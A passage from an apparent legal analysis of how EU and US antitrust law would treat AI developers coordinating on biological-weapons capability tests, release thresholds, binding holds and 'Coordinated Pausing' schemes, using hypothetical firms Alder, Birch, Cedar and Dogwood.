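European developers have more written guidance on standards than American ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), a standards agreement generally falls outside Article 101(1) if it meets four conditions:

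- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard, including the preparatory work.
- The procedure is transparent, so outsiders can follow planned, current and finished work in good time.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Everyone has effective access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The European Commission does not presume that an agreement is unlawful because it fails one of these conditions, but the companies must then assess its effects themselves. Companies without market power have less to worry about, because their standard could not restrict competition, but Alder, Birch and Cedar do have market power.

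Their shared method and recommended threshold could meet the conditions, but probably not if the three wrote them alone. The European Commission allows a small group to start the work so that it moves quickly, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. The three could therefore write a first draft and then open it to everyone. In 1986 the Commission found that X/Open, a group of computer companies, had restricted competition because outsiders could not influence its standards and members could use them first. It still exempted the group, partly because X/Open was willing to release its results quickly.

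A standards body would normally provide fair access by publishing its specification, but publishing the questions in a test about biological weapons could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a low score. The body could instead keep the questions secret and let any developer submit a model on the same terms as members. That seems consistent with the purpose of the fair-access condition, though the guidelines do not cover secret tests.

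These conditions are less necessary for published results, because there is no common requirement to meet. But if the three agreed to use only one tester, they might restrict competition in testing. The European Commission accepts that such exclusivity may be justified for a time, for instance to recover high start-up costs.

The binding hold fails the condition that compliance be voluntary. The European Commission says that binding members to make only compliant products greatly increases the risk to competition and can sometimes be a restriction by object. Using a standard to pressure outsiders not to sell other products is also a restriction by object, and the three would apply that kind of pressure by refusing to rent outsiders computing power.

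Hua and Belfield reached much the same conclusions in 2021, under the previous version of the guidelines. They examined the Partnership on AI, whose best practices were voluntary. They expected many companies to adopt its standards anyway because the partnership's members were so large, and this made a fair procedure more important. The partnership had no formal vote, so they advised it to publish a clearer account of how it made decisions and used public comments.

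Hua and Belfield also considered rules on releasing dangerous research and products. Voluntary guidance would usually be lawful, but an agreement not to release something at all could limit output and therefore be a restriction by object. They thought such strict rules were much less likely than guidance. The plans for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 make their warning about these agreements more relevant than when they wrote it.

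The European Commission is more lenient towards sustainability agreements, which may bind members to a minimum standard if they remain free to exceed it. Its definition of sustainability includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, but it is unclear whether it covers protection from biological weapons. Even if it does, the binding hold would not qualify as a sustainability standard, because the Commission excludes agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned.

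A binding promise to run the test before every release would have a better chance of passing antitrust review. The members would exceed the 20% limit on combined market share, so they would instead have to show that the promise did not significantly raise prices or lower quality. They would also have to let other developers adopt the standard later and avoid exchanging unnecessary commercial information.

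### Whether the binding hold could earn an exemption

The three developers could still defend the hold under Article 101(3), but they would have to meet all four conditions, the first of which is a real benefit. Hua and Belfield think that keeping dangerous research from malicious users should count as an improvement in safety or security. Proving that benefit is harder, because the developers would have to estimate how much the hold reduced the chance of an attack that had never happened. Reports from public authorities or recognised academic bodies would help, since the European Commission considers them particularly valuable evidence of benefits to society.

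The hold must also be indispensable, and the European Commission says that making a standard compulsory for an industry is "in principle not indispensable." The developers could reply that a company loses customers if it waits alone. The Commission accepts a similar argument for some sustainability agreements, at least in an initial phase, when the first company to invest in a greener product might lose out to imitators.

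However, Hua and Belfield suggest milder alternatives to a total hold, such as releasing only to trusted recipients or leaving out the dangerous part. Alder could sell its model for programming immediately and block detailed questions about viruses until the safeguards were ready. A total hold would be unnecessary if the block worked, but the developers would have a stronger case for one if users could easily get around it.

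The condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit creates a less obvious problem. In sustainability cases, the European Commission can count benefits to society only to the extent that they reach the product's own customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million of the EU's 450 million people subscribe to the three developers' models, and that a 90-day delay costs each subscriber €10. The delay reduces the chance of an outbreak that would cost each person in the EU €1,000 by one in a thousand, which is worth €1 per person.

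The hold looks worthwhile for society, which gains €450 million and loses €100 million. But the agreement fails because subscribers receive only €10 million of that benefit while losing €100 million. With good survey evidence, the developers could also count what subscribers would willingly pay to protect other people. If there were 300 million subscribers, each losing only 50 cents, the hold would pass this condition because each would gain more than they lost from the delay. Hua and Belfield also expect trouble with this condition, since the benefits of withholding research are harder to measure than the battery life of a fire alarm.

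The last condition, that competition must not disappear, may be the easiest to meet. The European Commission accepts that a sustainability agreement can cover a whole industry if the companies still compete strongly on something important, such as price. It can also accept a temporary loss of competition that has no lasting effect. A 90-day hold might qualify if it happened rarely, but perhaps not if every new model scored above 50.

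Another possible defence comes from the EU Court of Justice, which, as the European Commission notes, has allowed some restrictions that were inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. The court assessed anti-doping rules for swimmers this way in 2006. But in December 2023, in a case about football's European Super League, it ruled that this approach does not cover restrictions by object. The defence might therefore help with a compulsory test, but probably not with the binding hold.

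### Where the two systems differ

| Design | Risk under Section 1 | Risk under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Low, especially if each developer hires the tester separately | Low if scores appear at launch |
| Shared method | Fairly low, under the rule of reason | Low if the work is open and members can use other tests |
| Recommended threshold | Moderate, because a court may infer a promise to follow it | Low to moderate if it is voluntary in practice |
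| Binding hold | High, possibly under the per se rule | High, with an exemption possible but unlikely |

European and American law differ most on the recommended threshold. European developers can design it to meet published conditions, while American developers have no current general guidelines and would have to rely on older court cases. However, European law is stricter on exchanges of unreleased scores.

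The legal systems have different rules for the binding hold but would probably reach the same result. Only in Europe could the developers rely on evidence of lives saved, and even there they would probably lose because they had less restrictive options.

### "Coordinated pausing"

A published proposal goes further than the binding hold. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme for frontier AI developers, which Felstead summarises in five steps:

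1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models too.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

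The scheme covers training and research as well as sales, so it restricts more activity than the binding hold does. It can also stop a developer whose own model has passed. If Alder's model scores 60 and Birch's similar model scores 30, Birch may still have to pause. This is a sensible safety precaution, because the test may have missed an ability that both models have. To an antitrust court, though, Birch would be holding back a product because a competitor's had failed.

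However, the scheme has no fixed waiting period. A developer that makes its model safe in three weeks can resume work then, which makes the pause easier to defend than a 90-day hold. But a pause could last for years if nobody found a solution.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause. In the first, developers make no commitments but face public pressure to pause. In the second, they sign a contract with one another. In the third, each developer signs an agreement with the same outside auditor. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a contract among developers is much riskier than a voluntary or legally required pause.

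The design with a shared auditor is the hardest to classify. Each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's has failed. Felstead thinks this could work like a coordinated limit on output, because one company's failure would suppress another's production. But he thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers at least an argument for the rule of reason.

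Separate contracts would probably protect developers less than they might hope. A developer is unlikely to promise to stop work after a competitor's failure unless it expects its competitors to make the same promise, and a court could infer an agreement from that. The Supreme Court inferred one in *Interstate Circuit*, although the film distributors had no known contract with one another.

The scheme may also give a company that is behind a reason to fail the test. Suppose Cedar is six months behind its competitors. If its model fails, Alder and Birch may have to pause better models that were nearly ready for sale. Cedar loses time too, but it may catch up during the pause. An independent auditor would make it harder for Cedar to fail on purpose, but Cedar would still gain from putting little effort into its safeguards.

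In the "Assist Clause" of its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. Once the two companies worked out the details, they might have an unlawful agreement to limit output. The clause does not define a safety-conscious project, so it is unclear when that would happen.

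Hua and Belfield also examine the Assist Clause and warn that if a developer slows down to carry out an earlier agreement, an authority can treat the agreement and the slowdown as one continuous infringement, even if the developer seems to act alone. They think a developer that moves its researchers to safety work has a better chance of an exemption than one that dismisses them, because customers may benefit from the safety work. The research step in Coordinated Pausing might help developers get an exemption for the same reason.

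### Small developers, open-weight models and certificates

A common test can hurt developers that had no part in writing it. Suppose the biological weapons test costs €500,000 per model. That is 0.025% of annual sales for a developer that sells €2 billion a year, but 10% for one that sells €5 million. The European Commission wants any body with the exclusive right to test to charge a reasonable fee, proportionate to the cost of the work. This prevents overcharging, but it does not help the small developer, because a fairly priced test still costs both companies the same.

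The body could base its fees on sales, or exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. SAFA's reported plan to leave many open-model developers out of its first evaluations would have a similar effect. An exemption saves small developers money, but they may have to follow the rules a year later without having helped to write them. To meet the EU condition on participation, SAFA would have to let these developers take part from the beginning.

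Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, raise a harder problem. Suppose Alder's model and an open-weight model both score 70 without safeguards. Alder adds a filter that lowers its score to 20, and users cannot remove it because the model runs on Alder's servers. The other developer adds the same filter, but users can delete it after downloading the model, so the tester keeps that model's score at 70.

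The open-weight developer might call this discrimination. In one of its examples, the European Commission says that a safety standard would probably restrict competition if its technical details excluded a newcomer's equivalent product without objective justification. But the two AI models are not equivalent if an attacker can remove the safeguards from only one of them. The body should still accept other ways of reaching the same result, such as removing dangerous biological material from the training data. The standard would be much harder to justify if it required server-side filters even for models that could not answer the dangerous questions.

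Customers can turn a voluntary standard into a compulsory one. A hospital can decide by itself to buy only certified models. But if most hospitals, banks and insurers made the same choice, a developer without a certificate would have few customers left. In Europe, the members would then have to make sure outsiders could get certified on fair terms.

A 1995 decision about Dutch crane hire concerned a certification body that barred its members from using uncertified subcontractors. According to the passage quoted by the European Commission, such a ban might be harmless if the certification system is completely open, independent and transparent, and accepts equivalent guarantees from other systems. This suggests that an AI developer that had passed an equally good government test should not have to pay for the members' test too. If the members urged customers to reject the government test, an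 excluded developer could use this as evidence for a boycott claim.

### A threshold that mostly delays a rival

A threshold can apply to everyone and still delay only one company. Suppose the next models from Alder, Birch and Cedar would score 40, 45 and 48, and a newcomer, Dogwood, has built a model for drug research that scores 65. Any threshold from 48 to 64 would hold back only Dogwood.

The members may still have acted properly, since a model that knows a lot about viruses may be more useful to attackers as well as to drug companies. But if the test mistakes ordinary medical knowledge for help with weapons, Dogwood has a good complaint. An authority would ask who chose the number, why, and whether they already knew the scores. Hua and Belfield warn that the vague line between dangerous and harmless research makes it easy to bias release rules against a rival or a newcomer. If companies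 did that deliberately, an authority would probably treat the rules as part of a plan to exclude competitors.

The members can reduce this risk by having independent experts choose the threshold before anyone has tested the next generation of models. The experts should base it on what an attacker could do at each score, and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

Even a well-chosen threshold may cost a newcomer more than it costs an established company. During a 90-day hold, Alder can keep selling last year's model, while Dogwood has nothing to sell. If Dogwood spends $2 million a month, it needs another $6 million to survive the wait, which a small company might not be able to raise.

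The members could share the burden more evenly by applying the threshold to models already on sale. That would also be safer, since an old model that scores 55 is as dangerous as a new one with the same score. It would be expensive for the members, because they might have to withdraw a product customers were using. But if they exempted their old models without a good reason, a plaintiff could argue that the rule was meant to protect their sales.

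### What lower legal risk costs in safety

Developers could avoid most antitrust risk by choosing published results, but then nobody would have to hold back a dangerous model. Customers might not punish a developer for a bad score, since most victims of a biological attack would not be its customers. Publication could also help an attacker choose the most useful model. To reduce this risk, the tester could report scores only after the developer had added safeguards, or report only whether a model scored above a certain level.

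A shared method makes careless decisions easier to see, but it does not prevent them. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar set their thresholds at 40, 60 and 80. Alder and Birch would hold back a model that scored 75, while Cedar would release it. An attacker needs only one model, so Cedar's choice would largely determine how well the public was protected.

Developers are most likely to ignore a recommended threshold when it matters most. Suppose a 90-day wait costs Birch $300 million in sales if Alder releases a new model in the meantime, but almost nothing if Alder waits too. Birch can't be sure that Alder will wait, so it has a strong reason to release first. Felstead quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher who warned that, even if one developer wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up." The quote is an insider's view of the pressure and does not show how often developers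 would ignore a recommendation.

The binding hold deals with that pressure only among the members. A nonmember with 5% of the market could release a model that scores 70 the same day, although losing access to the members' computing power might persuade it to join. The hold also starts only when a member has a finished model, so someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company during the 90 days. Coordinated Pausing would reduce that danger by stopping training earlier, but it would restrict competition more.

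Developers can make the weaker designs more effective without binding one another. Each could publish its own threshold and write it into its customer contracts, so that customers could demand compensation if the developer broke that commitment by releasing a model. Each developer would have to choose its threshold and contract terms alone. The body could also ask any developer that departed from the recommended threshold to explain why publicly. Birch could still release a model that scored 60, but it would have to tell its customers what it had done about the danger. The legal risk would rise if the other members judged whether Birch's reasons were good enough, because the recommendation would then start to work like a rule.
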